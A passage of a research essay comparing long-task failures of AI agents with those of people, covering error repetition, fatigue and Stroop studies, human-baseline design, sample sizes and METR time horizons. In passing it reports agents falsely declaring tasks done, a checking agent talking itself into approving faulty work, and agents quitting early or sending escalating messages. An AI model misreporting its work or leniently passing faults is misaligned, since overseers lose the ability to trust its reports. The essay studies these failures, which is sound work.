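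It isn't clear how much this matters for current agents. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, as most agents now do, were just as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. However, these models didn't refer back to their earlier answers, which may be why the errors didn't affect them, and an agent that runs a shop can hardly ignore what it did last week. Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs from three tests of agents and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled the effect. They caution that deciding which steps were wrong in such runs is subjective.

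Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied a narrower form of the problem, in which an agent repeats a call that has just failed. Gumaan measured how the record of a failure changes the probability of writing the same call again:

G = log P(call, before the attempt) − log P(call, after the failure is on record)

G is positive when the error message makes the failed call less likely, as it should. G was negative in all six small models tested. The odds of each token in the failed call went up by a factor of about 2.8. When Gumaan compared four possible actions, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

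Gumaan separated the two parts of the change by replacing the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. About 83% of the harm came from having the call's words in the context, whatever the message said. An instruction not to repeat the call didn't help, but replacing the exact call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. A person who keeps trying a key in the wrong lock may look much the same, but presumably isn't copying text. The main reason for caution is that these models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, and the copying effect was smaller in the larger ones.

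Some evidence points the other way. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error went on to recover from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of errors of a different type. So a record of an earlier error can apparently help an agent if it also shows how the agent fixed the error. Some of the difference may exist only because certain types of error are always easy to fix.

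The same copying might explain why an agent stops using the correct format for its tool calls. In one long run, o3-mini wrote a few calls as ordinary sentences. Those sentences were then the most recent examples in its context, and it may have copied them, adding more examples each time. This explanation is a guess based on that one run. A person who presses a button to move to the next day can't make this mistake, although a person typing commands might.

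Imitation is harder to confirm. Models learn from text that includes stories about bored, lonely and despairing characters, so an agent that has written "the business is dead" may go on to write what such a character would write next. Gemini's narration of a listless agent and Sonnet's entries in the style of a crime database read that way, but this resemblance is the only evidence. In the closest research, which is about personality, Sinha and colleagues cite findings that larger models shift more in personality over long conversations, and suggest that their own models drifted towards a personality that makes mistakes.

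An experimenter could test whether an agent is imitating stories by rewriting its gloomy messages in a flat tone, without changing the facts, and restarting the run. If the agent then goes back to selling drinks, the tone probably caused the failure. But people borrow from stories too, and a clerk might write a tragic email partly for fun, so even this result wouldn't show that all despairing messages are unique to machines.

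### Causes found only in people

A model needs no sleep or food, and its parameters don't change during a run. A person who fails on day 40 of a task may have failed more because of poor sleep the night before than because of the 39 days of work. *Correlation Between Screen Time, Sleep Duration, and Stroop Effect*, a study of first-year medical students, cites experiments in which severe or sudden sleep loss impaired people's vigilance, decisions and ability to hold back a response. But ordinary differences in sleep of about an hour didn't predict how the students did on a test of holding back responses. When a person's failure is compared with an agent's, an all-nighter would therefore be a serious alternative explanation for the person's failure, but a slightly short night probably wouldn't be.

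Hunger is easier to identify as a cause. If a person stops checking just before lunch and resumes afterward, the timing is a fairly clear sign that hunger was responsible. A model has no equivalent of hunger.

A person can also leave for a better job. If a clerk quits the mug shop in week three because a café down the road pays twice as much, the clerk has abandoned a task that was still possible, but for a reason no agent could have. Agents do respond to incentives in their instructions, as GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have done when it earned first place by hardly spending anything, but they have no other job to take. A large bonus for finishing would test whether people leave for this reason. If people who get the bonus stay to the end, it would be misleading to count the earlier departures as the human version of an agent's silence.

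Some causes of failure could affect both people and agents. After 39 days of mostly empty order pages, a person learns to expect an empty page. The agent's context may also hold hundreds of checks that found nothing, and a model continuing that text might well predict another empty one. The two processes differ in detail, but both depend on how rare orders have been. An experimenter could test this by sending more orders in the early weeks and comparing how often people and agents keep checking later.

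### Six tests that separate the causes

An experimenter can save an agent's run at the point of failure and restart it many times. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a single restart is weak evidence. An experimenter can't restart a person this way, so the human side of each test needs separate groups of people.

The simplest test is to give both the person and the agent a rest. For an agent, a rest is a pause in which the harness adds nothing to the context, not even the time. The model reads the same text after the pause as before, so the pause should make no difference. If the agent improves, something else has changed, such as a delivery that arrived in the meantime. The result for people is more informative. If people start checking again after a few days off, they were probably tired or bored, and the agent's failure only looks like theirs. If they come back rested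 but still think checking is pointless, agents might share the cause.

A fresh context with accurate notes removes the old text but keeps the facts. If the agent then resumes its checks, the cause was in the accumulated text, perhaps its length, its mistakes or its tone. If the agent stops again, the cause is more likely the model's approach to the job, or the job itself. Anthropic found that summarising the old text in place didn't reliably stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from finishing early, so it needed a completely fresh context. The nearest equivalent for people is a new clerk with a good handover, since the old clerk can't forget the past 40 days.

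The experimenter has to write the notes, because the agent's own might contain the false belief. In the mug shop, the agent's notes would include the line about orders coming by email. Running the test once with the agent's notes and once with corrected ones would show how much that line mattered.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, measured the effect of one false line. They saved runs in a set of simulated everyday apps just after an agent had changed some data, then had two models continue from there. When the change had not actually happened, a receipt reporting success cut the share of completed tasks to 28%, from 45% with a receipt reporting failure. When the change had happened, the success receipt raised the share from 38% to 49%.

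Replacing past errors in the record with correct steps of about the same length, as Sinha and colleagues did, tests whether old mistakes cause new ones. If the agent then does better, the errors were hurting its performance. If nothing changes, the length of the record or the task itself becomes a more likely cause.

This works well for sums, but mistakes in a shop also have effects outside the record. Deleting a rude email from the record doesn't remove it from the customer's inbox. In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues used 319 saved runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value in a grid, such as a meal in a weekly plan. When a note pointed out the mistake and gave the right value, 66% of the next few entries ended up correct, compared with 51% after a note with no information. But rewriting the record so that the agent seemed to have entered the right value lowered the share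 from 50% to 44%. The wrong value was still in the grid, and the agent may have had less reason to look for it. So the test is safe only if the experimenter also undoes the mistakes' effects outside the record, or if there were none.

Another drawback of cutting a failed call out of the record without replacing it is that the model may make the same call again. Gumaan found that exact repeats became 2.6 times as common, because the cut put the model back in the context that had produced the failed call. A tester who saw those repeats might wrongly conclude that past errors hadn't mattered. People can't take this test directly. New clerks could read different versions of a predecessor's log, but they wouldn't have made the mistakes themselves.

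Added feedback helps with so many kinds of failure that the test needs a comparison group. One group gets a daily list of missed orders, and the comparison group gets a message of similar length with no useful information. If both people and agents improve only with the list, both probably failed for lack of information. If people also improve with the empty message, monotony or isolation was part of their problem. A third group that gets no message is useful because some agents recover without help.

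An interruption, such as a question about the weather, should contain no information about the job. If people start checking again afterward but agents don't, monotony probably caused the people's lapse. If both start checking again, the result is ambiguous, because an interruption always gives an agent new text. The rest test can then help, since a silent pause also breaks the monotony for a person but adds no text for the agent. *ContinuityBench* provides a method for interrupting agents. It stops a run at chosen points, restarts it from the same half-finished state, and varies how much the agent learns about what happened before.

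The last test puts fresh people and fresh agents in the failing run's situation, with the same stock, inbox, notes and record. If most of the people read the note about email and also don't open the order page, the situation was misleading and the failure is probably shared. If the people open the page and the fresh agents don't, the failure begins to look specific to machines, although the people haven't spent 40 days in the shop. If fresh agents do open the page when they get the same shop without the record, the cause was somewhere in the record. This is probably the quickest human test to run, because each person needs about an hour rather than 40 days.

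*Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), from the agent company Letta, reports the agents' half of this test. Letta took tasks that a weak model had failed and asked other models to finish them from the state the weak model had left behind. They succeeded 11.2% of the time on average, compared with 26.3% on the original set of tasks. Some of that drop must come from selection, since tasks that one model has failed tend to be harder. Comparisons between versions of the test avoid this problem. Models did best when they saw only the state of the computer, worse with a summary of the failed attempt, and worst with the full record.

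This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that a truthful note helps, because the helpful note identified the mistake and gave the right answer, while Letta's summaries recounted what the failed agent had done. An accurate account of the wrong path is apparently less useful than being told that it was wrong. It is unknown whether people would also do worse with the full record, but this would be easy to test.

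### Two studies of decline

A decline in a model's performance as the text gets longer differs from human fatigue, although two studies from 2026 might suggest that models tire as people do. Human fatigue builds up with work and rest relieves it, while a decline with text length can appear before the model has done any work.

Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, studied nine open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They combined three measurements, taken as the model writes each token, into a score between 0 and 1:

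Fatigue Index = 0.40 × A + 0.35 × E + 0.25 × D

A is high when the model gives little weight to the original prompt. E is high when the model's uncertainty about the next token is above or below a normal range. D measures how far the model's internal state has moved since the end of the prompt. Marwah and colleagues chose the weights in advance and gave A the largest, but A alone did worse than guessing at detecting badly repetitive answers.

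The index rose as an answer got longer, and its correlation with repetition was between 0.82 and 0.86 on three sets of questions. Repetitive text is easy to predict and so affects E directly, which makes the correlation less impressive. Most of the experiments used a single model, OPT-2.7B, and no answer was longer than 120 tokens, or about 90 words. The index rose most steeply in the first five tokens, or about four words, which is too early to resemble human tiredness.

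One experiment by Marwah and colleagues suggests that length explains the decline. When they padded the prompt with irrelevant text, from 192 tokens to 1,446, the model gave almost no weight to the prompt from the moment it began to write. It had not yet produced anything, so work can't have worn it down. They also had no rest condition, and a pause with the same text would not have changed any of their three measurements. *Chatsparent* (2026), a demonstration tool based on the same signals, adjusts a model as it writes and improved its answers to multi-step questions, but this doesn't test the effect of rest. Marwah and colleagues call fatigue an analogy and warn against taking it literally. Their results show that small models decline over short answers, but provide little evidence about an agent on day 40.

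The other study, Patel, Wang and Fan's *Deficient executive control in transformer attention*, used the Stroop test, in which people name the ink color of a word that spells a different color, such as "blue" in red ink. Reading is so automatic that it interferes with naming the ink. Patel, Wang and Fan gave models pictures of up to 40 such words. The abstract appears in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*.

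When colour words were shown in ink of a different colour, GPT-4o named the ink correctly for 91% of words in lists of five, 57% in lists of ten and 15% in lists of 40, according to the PNAS Nexus press release *AI fails classic attention test*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy held steady up to 20 words but fell to 24% at 40. When lists also included words that matched their ink, accuracy on the mismatched ones fell to nearly zero. The researchers found similar results with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, which newer models have since replaced. People are slower when the word and the ink disagree, but they can stay accurate through long lists.

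This looks more like fatigue than the first study does, because accuracy is lower on longer lists. But the percentages are averages over whole lists, so they don't show whether accuracy falls within a list. GPT-4o got about 4.6 words right out of five, 5.7 out of ten and 6 out of 40. It could have started every list correctly and begun reading the words after the fifth or sixth, which would resemble a person losing concentration. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results don fit that pattern. If it had handled the first half of a 40-word list as well as it handled a 20-word list, it should have scored well above 24%. The length of the whole list therefore seems to have harmed even its early answers, which fatigue can't do. Scoring each word by its position would settle the question for both models.

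The collapse required both a long list and a conflict between word and ink. Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, reports that the models were almost perfect at naming the colours of rows of Xs. The abstract adds that they stayed excellent when the words matched the ink and could read long lists without trouble. Patel told Dolan that models lack a mechanism for enforcing a rule against a strong habit, but that more training could probably get them through longer lists. When a model wrote code to read the colours, it tended to solve the task perfectly. Patel regards this as dodging the test, like a person squinting to blur the words. In an agent trial, using code isn't dodging, because the code tool is part of the harness.

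Conflict between word and colour seems to affect bigger models less. *CogBattery* used a text version of the test. When word and colour disagreed, people's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 92.5%, and models' accuracy fell from 92.6% to 55.5%. The gap between models and people was much smaller among models with at least 27 billion parameters.

Any future claim about fatigue in agents needs a way to hold length constant. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), models counted while keeping track of a second task. Claude Sonnet 5 got only about two thirds as far as usual when it had to follow a chain of pointers, but nearly as far as usual when it had a similar amount of undemanding text, so the decline came from the extra work rather than the added text. The results for Gemini 3.7 Flash couldn't separate the two effects. The Sonnet result is evidence about load, meaning how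 much a model has to do at once, rather than fatigue. Showing fatigue would require finding a decline that grows with past work when the text and the present load stay the same, and there is little reason to expect one in a model that starts each step from scratch.

### Classifying eight common failures

False reports are the hardest to classify, because many are honest mistakes. In one set of 1,350 runs, Pakhomov and colleagues found that the agent declared the task done in 1,074. In 393 of those, the grid still held a wrong value that the software had accepted and confirmed. A person who saw the same confirmation could easily have made the same mistake. But agents are also lenient about work they can inspect. Anthropic observed a checking agent find real faults in a program, convince itself they were minor, and approve the work. People are often lenient about their own work too, so only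 a comparison could show whether agents are unusually lenient.

When messages escalate, it helps to judge the first complaint separately from later ones. Someone who thinks a supplier has kept their money will probably send a sharp email. Presumably far fewer people would go on to cut the deadline to one second, but nobody has given people the same inbox and counted how many do.

No experiment has varied the suspected cause of any of these failures in both agents and people under the same conditions, so every comparison in the table rests partly on judgment. "Inference" means that no experiment has tested the suspected cause in agents. "Partly tested" means that changing the suspected cause changed the behaviour of some models.

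| Failure | Human counterpart | Likely class | Strength of evidence | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandonment | Quitting, or winding down before the end of a shift | Look-alike: partly tested for finishing early near the context limit, inference for other cases | Moderate for one model, weak otherwise | Fresh context with accurate notes |
| Idling | A bored clerk who drifts off to do something else | Look-alike, partly tested | Moderate: hourly resets helped the island agents, but there was no human group | Silent rest for both, then a fresh context for the agent |
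| Missed rare events | A missed signal, or a check that never happened | Shared if both have learned to expect nothing, otherwise look-alike (inference) | Strong for people, very weak for agents | More orders in the early weeks |
| Repetition | Trying the same wrong key again | Look-alike, partly tested | Strong for small models and those that don't reason first, weak for current agents | Past errors replaced with correct steps of equal length |
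| False reports | Signing off work that isn't finished | Shared when the screen misleads, unclear when the agent could have known better (inference) | Good on how often they happen in one test, weak on causes | The true state shown just before the report |
| Misread delivery times | Taking a promised date as a guarantee | Shared (inference) | Weak: many similar runs, but old models and no human group | Fresh people and agents given the same email |
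| Lost tool format | Typing commands into the wrong window | Machine-specific (inference) | Weak: mainly one long run | Fresh people typing the same commands and getting the same stock reply |
| Escalating messages | A run of increasingly angry complaints | First complaint shared, extreme escalation machine-specific (inference) | Weak: a few striking runs by old models | Earlier messages rewritten in a flat tone, then fresh people given the same inbox |

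## Designing a human baseline under the same conditions

Most tests that could settle how to classify a failure need a group of people to do the agent's task. Researchers have to choose those people and decide how long they work, what they may use and whether they can leave. Three studies of long tasks made these choices quite differently.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested how well agents and people could reproduce the results of published machine-learning papers from scratch. Eight people with a PhD in the field, or studying for one, made three attempts at each of four papers, working part-time over four weeks. After the first week, only the best attempt at each paper continued. OpenAI's o1, a model since replaced, led in the early hours, but its score barely rose after the first hour, and people were ahead after 24 hours. On the three papers where people reached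 48 hours, they scored 41.4% and o1 scored 26.6%.

*UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people and models could work out hidden rules by experiment, such as how an imaginary species inherits its colour. The 33 people averaged 26.52 points out of 100, against 14.33 for the best model. If each person tried one of the three tasks, only a split of 17, 14 and 2 people fits the published averages. The highest human score, 47.5 on the genetics task, would then come from two people.

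*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), the most recent of the three, tested how well models and people design machine-learning experiments, which a separate coding agent then carried out. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each of eight tasks, and paid them an average of $119 an hour. Every run had 40 hours of computing time and 120 hours of elapsed time, and the best expert's attempt at each task became the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 reached comparable scores with less than half the computing time (a ratio of 2.3, 95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An expert's run cost $9,123 on average, and the model's cost $282.

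Taking the best of three attempts is a reasonable way to find out what an expert can do, but it would be a poor way to study how often people give up. If each person has a 30% chance of giving up, all three will give up on only 2.7% of tasks, so the baseline would make giving up look very rare among people.

### Who takes part

Starace and colleagues screened their participants with a technical test and gave them the papers they felt most confident about. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each expert to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours. Both steps make sense for measuring what a good researcher can achieve. In the mug shop, however, the owner wants to measure persistence, and a clerk who passed similar screening might also be unusually persistent.

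People who have done routine shop or office work would be a good choice for the baseline, and the only abilities they would need to be screened for are reading and typing. An advertisement for a week alone in a room will still attract people who don't mind being alone. The experimenter can't prevent this, but can recruit everyone through the same advertisement and assign them to groups at random, so that no group gets more of these people except by chance. It also helps to record how many people lost interest once they heard what the job involved.

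Forty runs of one model are more like forty attempts by one clerk than one attempt each by forty clerks. If the people's results vary more than the agent's, the reason may be that people differ from each other. That doesn't matter much to an owner who has already picked a model, but supporting a claim about agents in general requires testing several models.

### What "the same length" means

Matching clock hours is fair in that employers pay for hours and people tire as they work longer, but an agent may make thousands of decisions in the time a person needs for a few hundred. Matching simulated days keeps the rent, deliveries and seasons the same for both, though a person can click through a quiet month in minutes. Matching decisions gives both the same number of chances to make a mistake, but at a minute per message, a person would need 50 to 100 hours for one run of Vending-Bench 2.

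Jaffe and Sherburn instead limited computing time, which neither people nor models could extend. Their experts worked for a median of 67 hours, and the models ran for a median of 48. A person could hardly fit 67 hours of work into five consecutive days, so for people the 120-hour limit presumably counted only the time they spent working.

Hours are also hard to interpret in PaperBench, which took them from participants' timesheets and included time when a computer ran experiments unattended, for example overnight. A long overnight run could move someone from hour 10 to hour 20 without tiring them. The 24-hour point at which people overtook o1 therefore isn't 24 hours of human effort, and it is weak evidence about endurance.

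For the mug shop, it is probably best to match the number of decisions, because the failure consists of missing checks. The experimenter should still report clock hours, since a reader may care about tiredness, and simulated days, since a reader may care about the business.

### Interface, notes and contact

Giving people exactly the agent's interface may mostly test how well they type commands, even though it seems fair. Ying and colleagues cite Firestone's distinction between performance and competence. Someone capable of a task may still do badly because of how the test is set up.

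In TasteVal's best expert runs, a monitor rejected an average of 5.6 proposed experiments per run, against about 0.5 for Opus 5.5, even though the experts proposed only about twice as many. Most of the rejected human proposals left out details that the coding agent needed. Across all the experts, the rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten hours of computing time than in the first ten, so they were evidently still learning the format. The rejections used no computing time, which limited their effect.

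The screen people use can also affect a human baseline. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested people on questions about pictures. On V*, a set of questions about small details in large images, people got at most 60.6% right, compared with a published human score of 98.95%. The two tests used different selections of questions and different answer options, but Kang and colleagues suspect that some details were too small to make out on a screen that didn't allow zooming.

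In the mug shop, people could have a button for each of the agent's tools and practise until they can use them without mistakes. But buttons would prevent people from lapsing from the correct tool format, as o3-mini did. If the study is about that failure, a few people should type the commands instead.

Reliance on notes is harder to match. Luo and colleagues gave people and agents the same notebook, but an agent lost its oldest messages once it had more than 200 of them. People had no such limit, which may explain some of the gap between 26.52 and 14.33. A relay could imitate the limit by having each person work for an hour, leave a note for the next person and not return. This reproduces the forgetting but removes the tedium, so it can't replace a group of people who stay for the whole job.

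The experimenter also has to decide whether participants can use AI. Starace and colleagues allowed assistants such as ChatGPT, so their result is a baseline for people working with the models of the time. Jaffe and Sherburn banned AI help with designing experiments or interpreting results. A ban is essential in the mug shop, because participants could easily avoid the 400 dull checks by having an agent do them.

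A person and an agent with the same access to contact may not use it equally. In TasteVal, both the experts and the models could ask a helper program how the coding agent was getting on. Every expert did, with a median of 28 questions, but only 69% of the model runs did, with a median of 4. Similarly, if a person and an agent can both message the mug shop's supplier, the person may have much more conversation. Logging the messages at least shows how solitary each run was.

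### Feedback, pay and permission to leave

People should get the same information about their results as the agent does. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks, the ratio for Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance. Even a reliable drop couldn't show whether models cope worse than people without a visible score, because the experts had all worked with one.

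A person who gets the same stock reply, "please continue", after every check may conclude that somebody is watching, or that nobody is. It would be worth asking participants afterwards how they interpreted the message.

Pay has to give people a reason to do the job well without pressuring them to stay. A flat hourly rate is simple but rewards time spent, however well people work. A bonus for filled orders is closer to the agent's instruction to make money, and METR, an organisation that tests AI models, also pays people partly by results. A large bonus for staying to the end would be the worst choice because it would discourage quitting, which the experiment is supposed to measure.

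Rules about quitting can greatly change an agent's results. In PaperBench, most models often finished early, with a message that the work was done or that they had met a problem they couldn't solve. Starace and colleagues then removed the option to finish early and rewrote the instructions to encourage work in small steps. The score for o3-mini rose from 2.6% to 8.5%, and o1's rose from 13.2% to 24.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%, so the new instructions may have mattered as much as the ban on quitting.

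An experimenter can't stop people from quitting, so the fair solution is to let the agent quit too. A tool called "resign" would let it leave the mug shop openly, as a clerk can. Resigning differs from silently ceasing to check because the owner can replace a clerk who resigns.

The results should include dropouts, because excluding people who couldn't stand the job understates the human failure rate. Suppose that 40 people start and 28 finish, but four of those 28 fail because they stop checking orders. Of the 12 who leave, eight resign because they find the boredom unbearable, and four leave for outside reasons such as a sick child. The failure rate is 14% among those who finished. Counting the eight resignations as failures makes it 12 out of 40, or 30%, if the four who left for outside reasons would otherwise have succeeded, and 40% if they would have failed. The report should give this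 range and the reasons people left.

### Several human groups instead of one

Even if the experimenter makes all these choices well, the match will be rough. A person has a lifetime of experience with shops, parcels and late deliveries, and no instruction can remove it. People also go home, sleep and think about other things, while an agent can run through months of simulated time without a break. Removing one difference usually creates another. If the experimenter kept a clerk awake to match the agent's schedule, for instance, the baseline would mostly measure the effects of sleep loss.

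Varying the conditions on purpose is more useful, because with a single human score the result can depend on which condition happened to be chosen. Kang and colleagues gave people the same 960 picture questions under four viewing conditions. Average accuracy ranged from 66.9%, when people glimpsed the picture before seeing the question, to 81.0%, when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of the 20 models tested, 13 beat people in the hardest condition and only 6 in the easiest.

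Four groups would cover the main conditions in the mug shop:

| Group | Hours | Company at work | Told about missed orders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 2 | Others in the room | No |
| Monotonous | 40 | Others in the room | No |
| Isolated | 40 | None | No |
| Isolated with feedback | 40 | None | Yes, after each simulated day |

Each group differs from the next in one main respect. If the rested group checks the page reliably and the monotonous group doesn't, the long hours are the likely cause. If people check less only when they work alone, having company affects how much they check. If the isolated group starts checking again when given a daily list of missed orders, it probably lacked information more than stamina. An agent that fails like the isolated group but doesn't improve with the list probably has a different problem.

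### How many people

Small groups leave room for surprisingly high failure rates. If each person fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that none of n people fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance has dropped to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| People, none of whom fail | Failure rate could still be as high as |
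|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 59 | 5% |

One person's success, as in the original vending-machine test, rules out almost no human failure rates, and five successes without a failure are not much more informative. Beyond about ten people, dividing 3 by the number of people gives nearly the same answer as the formula.

The same problem affects comparisons. Suppose 3 of 10 agent runs fail and none of 5 people do. If people and agents were equally likely to fail, all three failures would still be among the agents 26% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of a difference. If none of 30 people failed, that chance would drop to about 1%.

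The baseline needs more people if some of them fail, as they probably will. If the true failure rates are 20% in one group and 50% in another, about 40 people per group give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. Detecting a difference between 20% and 30% would take nearly 300 per group, which few experimenters can afford. Experimenters with 40 people per group should therefore promise to detect only large effects.

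### A study of the mug shop

A feasible version would put 40 people in each of the four groups. One working hour stands for one simulated day, and each person is invited to check the order page ten times an hour. Five eight-hour days give 40 simulated days and 400 checks, with a new order appearing in about 20 of them. Everyone goes home at night. People in the isolated groups work alone in a room, without a phone.

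At the start of simulated day 30, the order page returns an error once and then works again. Every participant sees this error, including the rested group, who take over a copy of the shop that morning with accurate notes and run it for two simulated days. The experimenter can then compare rested participants with those who have already worked 29 hours, in the same situation and over the same two hours. The participants of most interest are those who decide, as the agent did, that orders must now come some other way.

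Agents would do the same 400 checks under matching conditions, with 40 runs per condition. Agents given a fresh context and accurate notes would correspond to the rested group. Company is the hardest condition to reproduce, and another agent to chat with is probably the closest match.

The main outcome in the 40-hour groups is whether a worker goes two whole simulated days without opening the order page, according to the software's log. Other measures would include:

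- the share of prompts followed by a real check
- the delay before each order reaches the packer
- reports that all is well while an order is waiting
- whether the worker recovers after the error, and how long it takes
- resignations, with the reason given
- daily ratings of boredom and sleep, for people only

At $25 an hour, the 4,880 hours of work would cost $122,000. A bonus of up to $200 for filled orders would add at most $24,000 for the three long groups. Rooms and supervisors would be extra. This is expensive, but 24 expert runs at TasteVal's average cost would come to about $219,000. The 160 agent runs would cost about $45,000, even at TasteVal's $282 each.

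The stopping rule should be written down before anyone starts. Recruitment ends at 40 people per group regardless of the results, because checking them after every few people and stopping once the difference seems significant would raise the risk of a false positive well above 5%. The only exception is that someone outside the research team would review distress after every ten people in the isolated groups and could close either group early to prevent harm. Each individual run continues through any amount of silence until the 400th prompt, unless the worker resigns, because one of the vending-machine agents started trading again after hundreds of idle messages.

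People who share a room may also influence each other. If one person in the monotonous group quits midweek and says the job is pointless, the others may follow. Ten rooms of four people therefore provide less information than 40 people working separately, and the analysis should allow for that. A small pilot would show whether this happens often and reveal any confusing instructions before the main study.

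### What to report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what developers should publish when they test models for dangerous chemical and biological abilities. Its guidance on human baselines applies equally well to other tasks. Developers should report the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They should give human scores with a measure of uncertainty, and describe any important difference between the human test and the AI test. They should also state how much time people had and used, what resources and incentives they got, and any signs of poor motivation.

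Several of the reasons for these items come from a 2025 paper on human baselines by Wei and colleagues, which McCaslin and colleagues cite throughout. According to McCaslin and colleagues, Wei and colleagues advise researchers to work out the sample size before the study, watch for bias in recruitment, motivate participants properly and adapt the test so that people can use it. Experimenters sometimes shorten the human test to save money, which can make its results less comparable with the model's. The temptation to do this is strong when the full test lasts a week, but a shortened version would leave out the long stretch of work that the baseline is meant to cover.

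PaperBench does fairly well by this checklist. Starace and colleagues describe recruitment, hours and equipment, and disclose that four of the human attempts had a faster processor than the agents because the usual one wasn't available. Luo and colleagues report how many people took part in their human trial and what tools they used, but not their hours, pay or recruitment, so it is hard to tell whether the participants did long work or a puzzle that is short for people but long for a model.

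Gaps like these are common. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (2022), Cowley, Natter and colleagues complained that machine learning had no agreed way to measure people for such comparisons. Kang and colleagues later checked 101 reports on picture-question benchmarks. Fifty-two had no human baseline, another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants, and only one mentioned a time limit. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports from three AI developers with the STREAM criteria and found that all three left out a few recommended details.

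A baseline for long solitary work also needs to record breaks, sleep, every contact with another person, and when and why each participant left. McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to say what evidence would have changed their conclusions, and whether they registered this in advance. The mug shop's owner could write down beforehand that if at least a quarter of isolated people stop checking, the agent's lapse won't count as evidence of a weakness specific to machines. Otherwise the owner could easily decide afterwards that whatever people did was normal.

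### Ethical limits and cheaper evidence

An ethics board would have good reason to refuse a 40-day version of this study, because some people suffer badly in isolation and nobody can reliably identify them beforehand. Luo and colleagues relied on an informal review by their peers, which may be enough for a study of puzzles but wouldn't be for one that isolates paid participants. Even a 40-hour version seems to need, at minimum, nights at home, a button that reaches a person immediately, and a follow-up conversation.

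Consent also limits how the experimenter can schedule pay. Luo and colleagues told participants that they could withdraw at any time without penalty. That promise means little if most of the money arrives on the last day, so people who leave early should get their wages for every hour worked, plus any bonus earned by then. Screening for mental illness would protect some applicants, but it would also leave a hardier group than the general public and probably lower the failure rate. The warnings need calm wording, identical for every group, because alarming preparations can produce symptoms on their own.

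Because of these limits, results from 40 hours of work with evenings off can't safely be extrapolated to 40 days alone. Simulated people, meaning models that imitate human participants, are a particularly bad substitute for human trials here because they probably under-represent fatigue and emotional states. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) give this warning in *Position*, a paper in favour of testing AI together with people. They also note that human trials are slow and costly and need ethical approval, and they see a use for simulated people in early screening.

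Records from existing jobs are more promising. Night guards scan tags on their rounds, and control-room software stores the time at which an operator acknowledged each alarm. People already do this work for months or years, so researchers can study it without isolating anyone. The records could show how often scheduled checks are late or missing, and whether the rate changes over a shift or over the first weeks in a job. If the records include what the worker saw, researchers could replay the same sequence to an agent and count its missed checks in the same way.

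Researchers would have to read workplace records carefully, because workers who hated the job have already left, and those who remain usually have a supervisor who will notice a gap. Some rounds in a handwritten log may never have taken place, so automatic timestamps are better evidence than signatures. Researchers also need the employer's permission and a way to protect the workers, who could lose their jobs over a file of missed checks.

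## Comparing how success falls as tasks get longer

METR has timed a large number of attempts by skilled people at a wide range of software tasks, and has run AI models on the same tasks. Both succeed less often as tasks get longer, but people's success rate seems to fall more slowly. The mug shop's owner wants to know whether people are better at recovering from mistakes or at sticking with a long job. The difference in METR's results could mean that they are, but it is weaker evidence than it appears, because METR collected the human data for another purpose.

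### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. The 170 tasks ranged from picking the right file out of four, which takes a few seconds, to projects of up to 30 hours.

To work out a task's length, they took the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, which is two hours. A fourth person who gives up after six hours doesn't affect the result. Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to its results. They write it with logarithms, but it is equivalent to:

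chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls. A model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.8 would complete 36% of four-hour tasks. It would reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of 21 minutes or less.

METR (2026) notes that a time horizon is not the length of time an agent can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent that succeeds on a 16-hour task may have run for only a few hours.

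A long series of small jobs doesn't count as a long task either. METR would treat 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By that rule, 40 days of hourly checks in the mug shop are a one-minute task done 960 times. The owner couldn't tell from even a horizon of several days whether the agent will still be checking at the end. An agent that misses checks at random would need to be 99.93% reliable on each one to have an even chance of making all 960. METR doesn't report horizons even at 99%, because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks.

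### The people who failed

Kwa and colleagues used 558 human attempts at tasks that take about a minute or more, and 286 of them succeeded. An appendix gives the same number of successes out of about 460 attempts, so the failure rate was about 38% or 49%, depending on which total is used. The participants were professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average, and they worked in the same software environment as the agents.

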